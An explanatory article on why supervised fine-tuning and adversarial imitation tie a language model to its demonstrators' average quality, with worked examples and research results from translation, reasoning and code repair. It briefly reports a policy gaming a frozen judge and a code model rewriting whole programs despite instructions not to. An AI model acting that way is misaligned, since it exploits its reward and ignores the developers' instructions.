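# Why training a model to match demonstrations limits it to the demonstrator's quality

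## Demonstrations, matching, and what "the demonstrator's quality" means

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of someone else doing it. A car can learn to steer from recordings of human drivers, and a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, can learn to answer questions from answers people have written. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the "expert" behind the examples as one or more proficient agents, and states that the learner is generally not designed to outperform that expert.

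People who train language models often say that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator, and that more examples cannot raise this limit because the examples set it. Verma (2026) gives this popular form of the claim in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook. A version of the claim can be proved in one line, but it concerns the quality of the average demonstration, which is lower than what most people mean by a demonstrator's level. The proof also depends on four conditions that real training only partly meets.

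### Policies, demonstrators and quality

A language model answers a prompt, the text a user gives it, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so we can treat the model as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer y to a prompt x. Researchers call such a rule a policy and write it π(y|x).

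The demonstrator is the person, group or model whose outputs serve as training examples. It is usually a human expert, but Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that a large, well-trained model such as GPT-4 can fill the role. Different people will answer the same question differently, and one person may write a careful answer in the morning and a sloppy one at night. The demonstration distribution, p_data(y|x), describes this variation by giving the probability that the demonstrator responds to a prompt x with the answer y.

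True quality, r(x,y), is a number representing how good an answer y to a prompt x really is. For an arithmetic problem, it might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a letter of condolence, it represents a judgement that nobody can measure exactly. Demonstrations contain prompts and answers but not their quality scores. The expected quality of a policy π, written J(π), is the average quality of its answers, with each answer weighted by its probability.

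The last piece is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero only when they are equal. The commonest is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum is over all possible answers. D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) are generally different, and one can be small while the other is infinite.

A demonstration-matching objective is one that reaches its optimum when the policy π equals the demonstration distribution p_data. The most familiar example is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to give high probability to each token of the demonstrated answers. This amounts to minimising D(p_data‖π).

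### Where matching comes in a language model's training

Pretraining on a very large body of text first produces a model that continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. SFT then teaches it to answer. Comparison-based training usually follows. People, or another model, judge which of two answers is better, a scoring model learns to predict those judgements, and the policy then trains to get high scores from it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces this order to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which used roughly 10,000 mostly human-written examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the final stage. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, kept the order with about a million examples and a million comparisons, then added a short stage in which an automatic check, such as comparison with a known correct answer, supplies the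 score.

The demonstrators have changed. Most of Tülu 3's examples came from other models, including GPT-4o. Developers have also returned to matching late in training. In several 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, they first train a set of specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. They then train one final model to bring its token probabilities closer to the specialists' on text that the final model itself generates. When a single specialist covers a prompt, the optimum is again to copy the demonstrator, which here is that specialist. A limit on matching therefore affects more than the early training in how to format an answer.

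### One prompt, four answers

Suppose that a prompt has exactly four possible answers.

| Answer | True quality | Demonstrator's probability | Starting model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Average quality** | | **4.9** | **5.1** |

The demonstrator's average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.9. The starting model, before any training on these demonstrations, gives nearly the same mix of answers, except that one time in twenty it gives D instead of B. D is worth four points more than B, so the starting model's average is 0.2 higher.

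So the model is already slightly better than its demonstrator, and it sometimes gives an answer that the demonstrator never gives. This can happen in practice. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models, describes models that may write things even the best annotators would not.

D(p_data‖π) is about 0.053, because the model gives each of the demonstrator's answers at almost the same rate as the demonstrator. But D(π‖p_data) is infinite, because the model sometimes gives answer D, which the demonstrator never gives.

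### The ceiling

If the policy equals the demonstration distribution, its expected quality equals the demonstrations' expected quality:

π = p_data implies J(π) = Σ p_data(y|x) · r(x,y) = J(p_data)

Two identical distributions have the same average quality, which completes the proof. In the example, perfect matching changes the model's probabilities to 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and its average quality falls from 5.1 to 4.9. The model no longer gives the answer worth 10, and it still gives the answer worth 1 three times in ten. If the qualities of A and C were swapped, training would produce the same policy, because training doesn't use the answers' quality.

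"Ceiling" is a slightly odd name for this limit, because matching the demonstrations makes the model's quality equal to theirs. A model that starts at 2 rises to 4.9, which is why developers use SFT. A model already at 4.9 can't improve further by matching them, and one that starts higher falls to 4.9.

Exact equality is an ideal, and one might suspect that the result collapses without it. It does not. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a bound for a policy that matches only approximately:

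|J(π) − J(p_data)| ≤ (r_max − r_min) · √( D(p_data‖π) / 2 )

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible quality, and with many prompts both sides use averages over the prompts. Qualities in the example run from 1 to 10, so the starting model's divergence of 0.053 allows a gap of up to about 1.5 points. The real gap is only 0.2, so the bound is loose, but it shrinks to zero as the divergence does. It also implies that a policy that beats these demonstrations by a full point must have a divergence of at least 0.025 from them. An objective that pushes the divergence below that figure therefore rules out a one-point improvement, even if the model is capable of it.

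### Three readings of the demonstrator's level

The average demonstration has a quality of 4.9. When people say that a model cannot exceed its demonstrator, they often mean a limit higher than this average.

"The demonstrator's quality" may mean the quality of the best demonstrator in a group. Suppose the demonstrations come in equal parts from two writers. The first gives A with probability 0.4 and B with 0.6, for an average of 6.8. The second gives B with probability 0.4 and C with 0.6, for an average of 3.0. Their pooled demonstrations have the same distribution as the demonstrator in the table. A policy that matches the pool scores 4.9, which is above the weaker writer's average and below the stronger one's. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if every expert answers the same prompts equally often, the matched policy is the average of the experts,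 so some expert always does at least as well as the policy.

The *Llama 2* paper uses this second reading when it calls a fine-tuned model "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". This is a correct upper limit for a matched policy, but the model's average quality is lower than the best annotator's because, as the same passage notes, the model also learns "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation". In the two-writer case, the difference is 1.9 points.

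Or they may mean the best single answer in the data, which here is A, worth 8. A matched policy gives A one time in five, so ten draws will include at least one A about 89% of the time. But picking it out requires a way to tell A from C, which matching does not provide.

The result concerns the first reading, the average of the demonstrations as recorded, which can differ from what the demonstrator is capable of. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) models a good expert whose actions are mixed with some noise before they reach the learner. If an expert's own answers average 8, and a fifth of the recorded answers are noise that scores 1, then the demonstrations average 6.6, and so does a policy that matches them. Developers often raise the average by discarding poor demonstrations before training. Dropping every C from the example raises it to about 6.6 as well. The matched policy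 is then limited to the average of the demonstrations they kept, and the improvement comes from whoever recognised that C was bad.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that language models trained to mimic people show capabilities beyond those of any one person. This can happen even when a model only matches the group's average. For example, a model that answers legal questions like an average lawyer and chemistry questions like an average chemist beats every individual lawyer and chemist over the two subjects together, but it doesn't beat the average demonstration on any prompt. The proof by Zhang and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that every expert answers every kind of prompt, while the equality for the average holds without that assumption.

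### What the result assumes

Four conditions stand between the one-line proof and an actual model.

1. There are enough demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues assume an infinite supply. With twenty demonstrations of the example prompt one would expect four As, ten Bs and six Cs, but six As and four Cs would be no great surprise, and a model that matched that sample would average 5.6. Many datasets hold a single demonstration per prompt, in which case the model has to pool what it learns across similar prompts, and what it ends up matching is partly its own guess.

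2. The model can represent the demonstration distribution, and training finds it. This can fail when the demonstrator sees something the learner does not, which *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* gives as a known problem in robotics and autonomous driving. Even where a good match exists, Zeng and colleagues point out that exact minimisation of the SFT loss is out of reach for policies of this kind, and they know of no study of how the leftover error affects performance.

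3. Users receive answers drawn from the policy's own probabilities, without alteration. Many systems instead use low-temperature sampling, which makes the most probable answers more probable still. At the extreme, a matched policy in the example would always return B, for a quality of 6 instead of 4.9.

4. The test prompts resemble the training prompts. Li and colleagues are explicit that their analysis sets no upper bound on performance for unseen prompts. Where the demonstrator has given no answers, there is nothing to match, and the model falls back on whatever it carries over from pretraining and from neighbouring examples.

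When the fourth condition fails, the model can end up worse than the demonstrator as easily as better. Verma trained a search agent on thousands of expert traces in which a person searched, got poor results, and searched again with a better query. On a real question, the agent searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma offers this as a case for rewards over imitation. It may be one, but the agent did worse than the people it was copying, so the ceiling set by their quality was not what held it back.

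The model's own text can also put it in an unfamiliar situation. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding words, but in use it predicts from its own. One poor token can lead to a passage unlike anything in the demonstrations, where further errors become more likely. Lambert discusses this problem as exposure bias. A model that matched the demonstrator perfectly would not have this problem, because it would produce each passage exactly as often as the demonstrator does. With an imperfect match, small errors can add up over an answer of several thousand tokens, and the average quality of the model's answers can fall well below that of the demonstrations, even on prompts it was trained on.

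## How supervised fine-tuning reproduces the demonstrator's errors

The quantity that supervised fine-tuning minimises is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the demonstrations:

L(π) = − Σ p_data(y|x) · log π(y|x)

Training averages this over the prompts. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token, which is what the software computes.

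### The two parts of the loss

Adding and subtracting the same term, Σ p_data · log p_data, splits the loss in two:

L(π) = H(p_data) + D(p_data‖π)

H(p_data) is the entropy of the demonstrations, −Σ p_data · log p_data, which measures how varied they are. Training cannot change it because it doesn't depend on π. The second term, the KL divergence, is never negative and is zero only when π = p_data, so the loss has its only minimum there. At that minimum, the model's average quality equals that of the demonstrations.

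In the four-answer example, with natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.03 and the starting model's loss is 1.08. The table compares the starting model with three other policies.

| Policy | A (8) | B (6) | C (1) | D (10) | SFT loss | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.08 | 5.1 |
| Perfect match | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.03 | 4.9 |
| Gives C less often | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.22 | 6.3 |
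| Never gives C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 6.6 |

The demonstrator mistakenly gives answer C three times in ten. A model that makes this mistake only once in ten is better than the demonstrator by 1.4 points, but its loss is higher than the starting model's. Further SFT on these demonstrations would train that model to make the mistake three times in ten.

D disappears for a slightly different reason. The demonstrator never gives it, so the loss has no term for it. D affects the loss only because the probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability given to D is unavailable to A, B and C. A model turns adjustable scores into probabilities, and if each answer had its own score, one step of training would change that score in proportion to p_data(y) − π(y). For the starting model, this difference is +0.05 for B, −0.05 for D and zero for the other two. D's score would fall just as fast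 if D were gibberish. Most possible texts are gibberish, which is why SFT helps a model that starts out weak.

A real model uses the same parameters to produce different answers, so training it on one answer can also raise the probability of similar answers that nobody demonstrated.

### How much better a near-match can be

A tighter bound than the one based on the KL divergence uses the total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move between answers to turn one distribution into the other:

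D_TV(p_data, π) = ½ · Σ |p_data(y|x) − π(y|x)|

The most that any such move can gain is the full range of quality, by shifting probability from the worst possible answer to the best. It follows that

|J(π) − J(p_data)| ≤ (r_max − r_min) · D_TV(p_data, π)

The starting model's distance from the demonstrator is 0.05, so the bound is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, while the actual gap is 0.2. Applying the standard inequality D_TV ≤ √(D/2) to this bound gives the earlier one, which was a maximum gap of 1.5. To beat these demonstrations by a full point, a policy must place at least a ninth of its probability differently from the demonstrator.

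That tightly restricts a model whose answers nearly match its demonstrator's, but models that write long answers rarely come so close. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, a very large reasoning model, with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it. They collected 840 answers from each model to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The difference in answer lengths alone implied a total variation distance of at least 30%, yet the models' scores differed by only 5.46 percentage points. Much of the difference between two models' answers is in wording, which doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

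So for long answers, the bound allows a model to be much better or much worse than its demonstrator, and the SFT loss doesn't distinguish the two.

### Several demonstrators

Most datasets come from many people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues give a short proof of their result, Proposition 1, that a matched model never beats the best of them. Suppose that k demonstrators, with policies f₁ to f_k, answer every kind of prompt equally often, so that the demonstration distribution is the plain average of their policies. Expected quality is a sum of probabilities multiplied by qualities, so the matched model scores the plain average of their qualities:

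J(p_data) = (1/k) · Σ J(f_i) ≤ max J(f_i)

An average can't be larger than its largest member, and it equals that member only if all the demonstrators are equally good. The result holds whatever mix of prompts the test uses, since each demonstrator's share is the same on every prompt. (The chess models in the same paper did beat the players they learned from, but only with low-temperature sampling.)

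The same argument works when the writers supply unequal shares of the demonstrations, as long as the shares don't change from prompt to prompt. If the writer who averages 6.8 supplies one demonstration for every four from the writer who averages 3.0, the target drops to 3.76. Hiring more writers of the weaker kind therefore makes the model worse, even though it enlarges the dataset.

### Why models usually fall short of the ceiling

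Limited data lowers a model's quality mainly on new prompts. On the training prompts, a model that memorised the answer frequencies in a small sample would do better than the demonstrator on some prompts and worse on others, and its average quality over many samples would equal the demonstrator's. On new prompts the model has to guess, and there are usually many more ways for a guess to be wrong than right.

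Exposure bias does more damage in longer answers. Suppose a model departs from anything the demonstrator would write once in every 10,000 tokens, and every token after the departure is bad. In answers of 1,000 tokens, about one in ten contains a departure, which on average spoils half the answer. That makes about 50 bad tokens per answer, compared with 0.1 for a model that recovers at once. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of bad tokens. Ross and Bagnell proved more generally in 2010 that with an error rate of ε per step over H steps, the total error can grow as ε · H².

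For years this was the standard explanation of why imitators perform poorly, and the standard remedy was to have the demonstrator correct the model's own attempts. Zhang, Gai and colleagues argue that it explains less than people think. They cite a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra, who showed that when the model can represent the demonstrator exactly, SFT needs no more data in the worst case than methods with live correction. A partial explanation is that the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences for its tokens, measured along the demonstrator's own text. If training makes that sum small, the model's distribution over whole answers is close to the demonstrator's, however long the answers are.

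To test this, Zhang, Gai and colleagues needed an expert that the student could certainly represent, so they made one from the student itself. They improved a small model with reinforcement learning, which trains on scores instead of examples, then trained the original model by SFT on the improved version's answers. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, the student reached the expert's accuracy. Training the student on its own attempts, with the expert's probabilities as the target, added nothing.

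Demonstrations from an outside teacher gave a very different result. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves more than 95% of them, but the student scored far below that. The student also lost more than two points on a test of general knowledge, while the student trained on the home-made expert's demonstrations lost at most half a point.

This is good evidence that SFT can reach its ceiling and that answer length doesn't prevent it. It is weaker evidence about why the outside teacher failed. The home-made expert was a lightly modified copy of the student, so the student already assigned its answers fairly high probability before training. The outside teacher differed from the student in size, style and habits, and the experiment doesn't show whether the failure came from these differences or from an inability to represent the teacher.

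The theory in the same paper does isolate that inability, which researchers call misspecification. For example, an expert might give a correct answer that is beyond the student 99 times in 100, and a different correct answer that the student could learn once in 100. The student can only choose between that second answer and a wrong one. After 100 demonstrations, there is a 37% chance that the second answer has not appeared. Until it does, the student is guessing and is right half the time, even though the expert is always right and a perfect student policy exists. The number of demonstrations the student needs grows in inverse proportion to how often the expert gives an answer it can use.

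Even with unlimited data, a student that can't reproduce the expert's answers may be less accurate than the expert. In another example from the paper, an answer is a point on a plane and is correct if it lies in the upper half. The expert's answers scatter around a point two units left and two units up, and 97.7% of them are correct. One student can move its answers up or down but not sideways. Its closest match is centred two units up, so it is also right 97.7% of the time, even though it misses the expert's horizontal position. A second student can only move its answers along the diagonal that rises to the right. Its closest match scatters answers around the centre of the plane, so half of them are wrong.

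By the same geometry, a student stuck three units up would outperform the expert. Misspecification can therefore make a model better than the expert as well as worse. Any improvement would be luck, because the training data doesn't indicate which half of the plane is correct.

### When the references are worse than the model

The most direct arguments that demonstrations limit SFT come from machine translation researchers. In their field, the demonstrations are human translations, called references, which people treated as the gold standard for decades. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) argued in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* that references no longer deserved that status, and that SFT "inherently caps model performance at the quality level of the training data".

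One study used about 2,000 sentences for each of five languages from FLORES-200, a respected set of professional translations. It compared these reference translations with the output of GPT-4 and ALMA-13B, a translation model that had itself gone through SFT on human translations. Two automatic scorers, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated each translation against the source text alone. For translation into English, the average KIWI-XXL scores were 85.3 for the references, 88.3 for ALMA and 89.2 for GPT-4, and ALMA's version scored higher than the reference 73% of the time. XCOMET ranked the three in the same order. For translation out of English, the references were still slightly ahead on average with both scorers.

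These numbers support the first half of the argument better than the second. ALMA was trained on human references, including some from FLORES-200 itself, but outscored them by three to four points when translating into English. This could not happen if SFT capped a model at the quality of its data. The one-line proof is consistent with this result because ALMA did not match its references exactly, and on a 100-point scale a model can gain three points by moving as little as 3% of its probability. Another possible explanation is that automatic scorers favour machine-like prose.

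A second experiment in the paper used better demonstrations. For each sentence, Xu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of the reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's translation, and ran SFT on those. The average KIWI-XXL score rose from 81.5 to 82.0 into English and fell from 82.7 to 82.4 out of English. A comparison-based method, trained on the same top-scoring translations paired with the lowest-scoring ones, reached 82.4 into English and 85.7 out of English. The better demonstrations raised the quality that SFT could potentially reach, but SFT barely improved, so its poor results here were partly due to a failure to match its demonstrations.

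The same scorers chose the winners and graded the results, which is a weakness. When Xu and colleagues selected with one scorer and graded with another, the gains remained. Human judges also rated 400 Chinese-to-English translations and gave the new model 5.16 out of 6, against 4.86 for ALMA. But they didn't rate the references, so only automatic scores supported the claim that the references were worse.

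Human annotators have since provided evidence for that claim. At WMT, the field's annual competition, annotators mark individual errors in both the systems' translations and the references. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews these annotations for 2022 to 2024. In the first two years, the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it ranked first in none of the three, and the two English-to-German references came sixth and ninth of nineteen. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one marked error. A reference with errors can still be better than the systems' translations, though. In 2022 the English-to-Chinese reference ranked first despite errors in 86% of its segments.

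Developers reuse old WMT test sets as SFT data, so models are trained on the reference translations in them. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 500 examples from ALMA's training set, which comes largely from those test sets. Professional translators marked wording that followed the source language too literally to sound natural. Such wording made up more than a fifth of the text in 40.4% of the English-to-Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German-to-English ones.

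Models trained to translate have the same fault, and there are signs that they learn it by imitation. When Li, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to polish its own translations, the share with serious literalism fell from 43% to 25%, so the model could write more naturally than it did when asked to translate. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, so this result is only suggestive. In a stronger test with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, rewriting the reference translations before SFT, or dropping the least natural ones, made both models' translations more natural. Of all the translation results, this one comes closest to showing directly that SFT passes on the demonstrator's errors.

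Training on quality scores after SFT tends to move a model away from its references. In *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026), an English-to-Chinese translation system went through SFT and then reinforcement learning. Its BLEU score, which counts word sequences shared with the reference, fell from 55.3 to 52.4, while its error score improved from −5.45 to −4.58, where zero means no errors. The reward came from automatic judgements of quality, so some of the improvement may reflect biases in those judgements.

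Reference translations can still be useful. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) compared SFT on roughly 1,000 reference translations per language with reinforcement learning on the same source sentences without the references, using small translation models (0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters) in 13 languages. After three passes through the data, SFT was ahead on average. In Arabic, SFT gained 1.27 points and reinforcement learning gained 0.10, but reinforcement learning did better in Basque.

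The main measure counts overlap with a reference, which favours SFT. In Yoruba, SFT increased the overlap but lowered the score on COMET-22, a learned measure of translation quality. Still, small models like these probably translate worse than the people who wrote the references, and a model that is worse than its demonstrators improves by copying them.

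## How adversarial imitation penalises answers better than the demonstrator's

SFT trains a model on the demonstrator's text, whereas adversarial imitation trains it on its own answers and gives each one a score. The score estimates how likely the answer is to have come from the demonstrator, so it doesn't measure quality, although using a score makes the method look more like training for quality. An answer the demonstrator would never give gets a low score, whether it is worse or better than the demonstrator's.

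Adversarial imitation comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to produce images while a second learned to tell them from real ones. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) adapted the idea to sequences of decisions, such as the movements of a simulated robot.

### One round of training

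For a language model, a round has four steps.

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts.
2. The developer mixes these answers with demonstrations and trains a discriminator, usually another language model, to estimate the probability that a given answer came from the demonstrator.
3. The discriminator scores the policy's answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable.
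4. The updated policy produces new answers, and the discriminator trains again on those.

The demonstrations affect the policy only through the scores, so the result depends on what a well-trained discriminator computes.

### The optimal discriminator

Suppose that the discriminator trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and policy answers, and that it gives the answer y a probability d of being a demonstration. The standard training objective rewards it for y by

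p_data(y|x) · log d + π(y|x) · log(1 − d)

The slope of this expression is p_data/d − π/(1 − d), which is zero at a single value of d. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to prove that the best possible discriminator is

D*(x,y) = p_data(y|x) / ( p_data(y|x) + π(y|x) )

For the starting model in the four-answer example, D* is 0.5 for answer A, 0.53 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. So answer D, which is worth 10, gets the lowest reward, and the answer worth 1 gets the same reward as the answer worth 8. This happens because the formula depends only on how often the demonstrator and the policy each give an answer, not on the answer's quality.

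### From the score to a divergence

Putting D* back into the discriminator's objective and summing over all answers gives

2 · JS(p_data, π) − log 4

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p_data + π)/2:

JS(p_data, π) = ½ · D(p_data‖m) + ½ · D(π‖m)

A policy that makes the discriminator's task as hard as possible therefore minimises this divergence, which is zero only when π = p_data. The divergence is 0.018 for the starting model. It cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so it stays finite even though D(π‖p_data) is infinite. When π = p_data, D* is one half for every answer, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes such a discriminator as uninformative.

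Developers can turn the discriminator's output into a reward in several ways, and the choice determines which divergence the policy minimises. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these rewards. Their formulas are simplest in terms of the odds, D*/(1 − D*), which equal p_data/π. The table applies the formulas to the starting model.

| Reward | Divergence | A (8) | B (6) | C (1) | D (10) |
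|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(odds) | D(π‖p_data), the reverse KL | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | −∞ |
| log(1 + odds) | one half of Jensen–Shannon | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0 |
| √odds | squared Hellinger | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0 |
| D* itself | Vincze–Le Cam | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0 |

All four rewards rise with p_data/π, so they rank the answers in the same order, with D last. Damani and colleagues chose D* itself because it always lies between 0 and 1, which makes training steadier.

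The policies from the discussion of SFT compare as follows under that reward, with the discriminator retrained for each policy. A dash means that neither the policy nor the demonstrator gives the answer.

| Policy | A (8) | B (6) | C (1) | D (10) | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.500 | 4.9 |
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.487 | 5.1 |
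| Gives C less often | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | – | 0.458 | 6.3 |
| Never gives C | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.00 | – | 0.412 | 6.6 |

Among these policies, the better ones earn less reward. The model that gives C only a third as often as the demonstrator gets 0.75 for each C and 0.33 for each A, so the next update makes C more common. A policy worse than the demonstrator can also lose reward. One that always gave C would earn 0.23.

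*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-play fine-tuning is also an adversarial imitation game. It also points out that some demonstrations may be worse than the model's own answers, in which case the training signal is misleading.

### Why the discriminator has to keep training

If the developer froze the discriminator after the first round, matching the demonstrator would no longer be optimal. B has the highest score for the starting model, 0.53, so the policy would maximise its reward by always answering B. Its average quality would then be 6, better than the demonstrator's 4.9, but only by luck. If the starting model had given B half the time and C a quarter of the time, C would have had the highest score, and the policy would have ended up always answering C, which has a quality of 1.

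Retraining the discriminator undoes both outcomes. If the policy always answers B, the new discriminator's score for B drops to 0.33, while the scores for A and C rise to 1. The policy then gives A and C more often until their scores fall. It can settle only when all answers score the same, which happens when it gives each answer as often as the demonstrator does.

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) saw a frozen judge fail in this way. They trained a model to write research abstracts, using only biomedical abstracts as references and without telling the model the subject. In one run, the reward came from a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, which compared each abstract with a real one and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With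 a smaller judge that kept training, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and stayed about as varied as at the start.

A continually retrained discriminator can forget weaknesses it learned to spot earlier, and the policy can then return to them. Many developers therefore mix older answers from the policy into the discriminator's training data. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends explicitly on which of the policy's answers the discriminator trains against. For example, if earlier versions of the policy overused a phrase, the phrase can keep scoring badly even after the policy uses it only as often as the demonstrator does. This pushes the policy to use the phrase slightly less often than the demonstrator.

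### What moves the optimum

Ho and Ermon included an optional entropy term in their objective, which rewards the policy for varied behaviour. It moves the optimum away from the demonstrator and towards giving every answer equally often. That would help in the four-answer example, because the scores of 8, 6, 1 and 10 average 6.25. But a model that produced every possible text equally often would almost always write nonsense. Ho and Ermon set the term to zero in eight of their nine tasks.

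A KL penalty leaves the optimum somewhere between the demonstrator and the starting model, so it preserves the starting model's bad behaviours as well as its good ones. With D* as the reward and a penalty weight of 0.5, the trained model in the example gives the answer D just under 2% of the time, and its average quality is about 4.96. Weights in practice can be far smaller. Damani and colleagues used 0.001 in one experiment and no penalty in two others. With a weight of 0.001, the answer D almost disappears in the example.

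Developers add such terms mainly to make training stable. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that combining a KL penalty with a penalty on large rewards also speeds up learning. With K practice episodes and N demonstrations, the gap between the policy and the expert, measured with the penalties included, shrinks at the rate 1/K + 1/N.

Hiding part of the answer from the discriminator changes the optimum much more. Suppose that A and C are long, B and D are short, and the discriminator receives only the length. The demonstrator and the starting model both give long answers half the time, so every answer scores 0.5 and D is no longer penalised. A policy that gave A and D half the time each would match the demonstrator's mix of lengths perfectly, with an average quality of 9, but so would one that gave B and C half the time each, with an average of 3.5.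 The reward no longer limits the model to the demonstrator's quality, but it doesn't favour the better policy over the worse one.

Ho and Ermon compared their method with two older ones that matched only a limited set of features. On Ant, a simulated walking robot, both older methods did consistently worse than choosing actions at random.

Language-model developers often withhold part of the output from the discriminator. Damani and colleagues gave theirs summaries of stories because it relied heavily on length when given the full text. When a model reasons before it answers, the discriminator usually receives only the final answer. The demonstrator then limits the quality of the answers, but the model can use any reasoning to reach them.

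### Getting closer than SFT does

SFT and adversarial imitation have the same optimum, so it was puzzling that adversarial methods did so much better on simulated robots. On a humanoid, Ho and Ermon's method matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while supervised learning on the same demonstrations never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, found that most of the advantage came from penalising the policy for ending up in situations where the expert would rarely be, which supervised learning doesn't do.

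Language models have a further reason to benefit, because most demonstrations contain answers without the reasoning that led to them. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) tested this with a method called RARO, in which one language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers. The critic receives that answer alongside an expert's and has to pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and usually a smaller one for a tie.

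The simplest task used to test RARO was a version of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 2.0% of the puzzles before training, 40.7% after SFT and 54.4% after RARO. Training with a verifier, which checks answers automatically, brought the score to 57.7%. Letting the SFT model write more before answering didn't improve its accuracy, whereas the RARO model's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. The RARO model tried combinations, checked them and backtracked, none of which the SFT model did.

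On harder mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 44.2% right before training. It got 42.3% right when trained with SFT, 57.5% with RARO, and 66.2% with a verifier.

Poetry has no verifier, so Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the models' poems with the experts'. At 7 billion parameters, RARO's poems won 25.0% of the comparisons and the SFT model's won 5.9%. Poems as good as the experts' would have won about half, so RARO did much better than SFT but still fell well short of the experts it was imitating.

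The critic compares pairs of answers, as people do in comparison-based training, but it is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer rather than the better one. If the policy began to write reliably better poems than the experts, the critic would get the most reward by picking the worse poem in each pair as the expert's, and the policy would no longer be rewarded for the better one.

Other models trained this way also end up close to the demonstrator's quality. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model against a discriminator that compared its answers with GPT-5-Chat's. On an automatic evaluation of chat answers, the model became "comparable to its teacher".

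### What a discriminator misses, and what a verifier adds

Matching only raises accuracy if the discriminator learns to recognise correct answers, and Damani and colleagues found cases where it didn't. They collected 22,000 faulty Python programs with human fixes and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make such repairs. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as the human programmers had. These were easy to detect, but the model's accuracy didn't improve. A policy that fully matched the human fixes would have passed the tests, because those fixes work.

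The paper's own method, VARL, multiplies the discriminator's score by the result of automatic tests, so a wrong answer receives no reward however human it looks. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as training with the tests alone, and kept the edits small. The model trained with the tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to.

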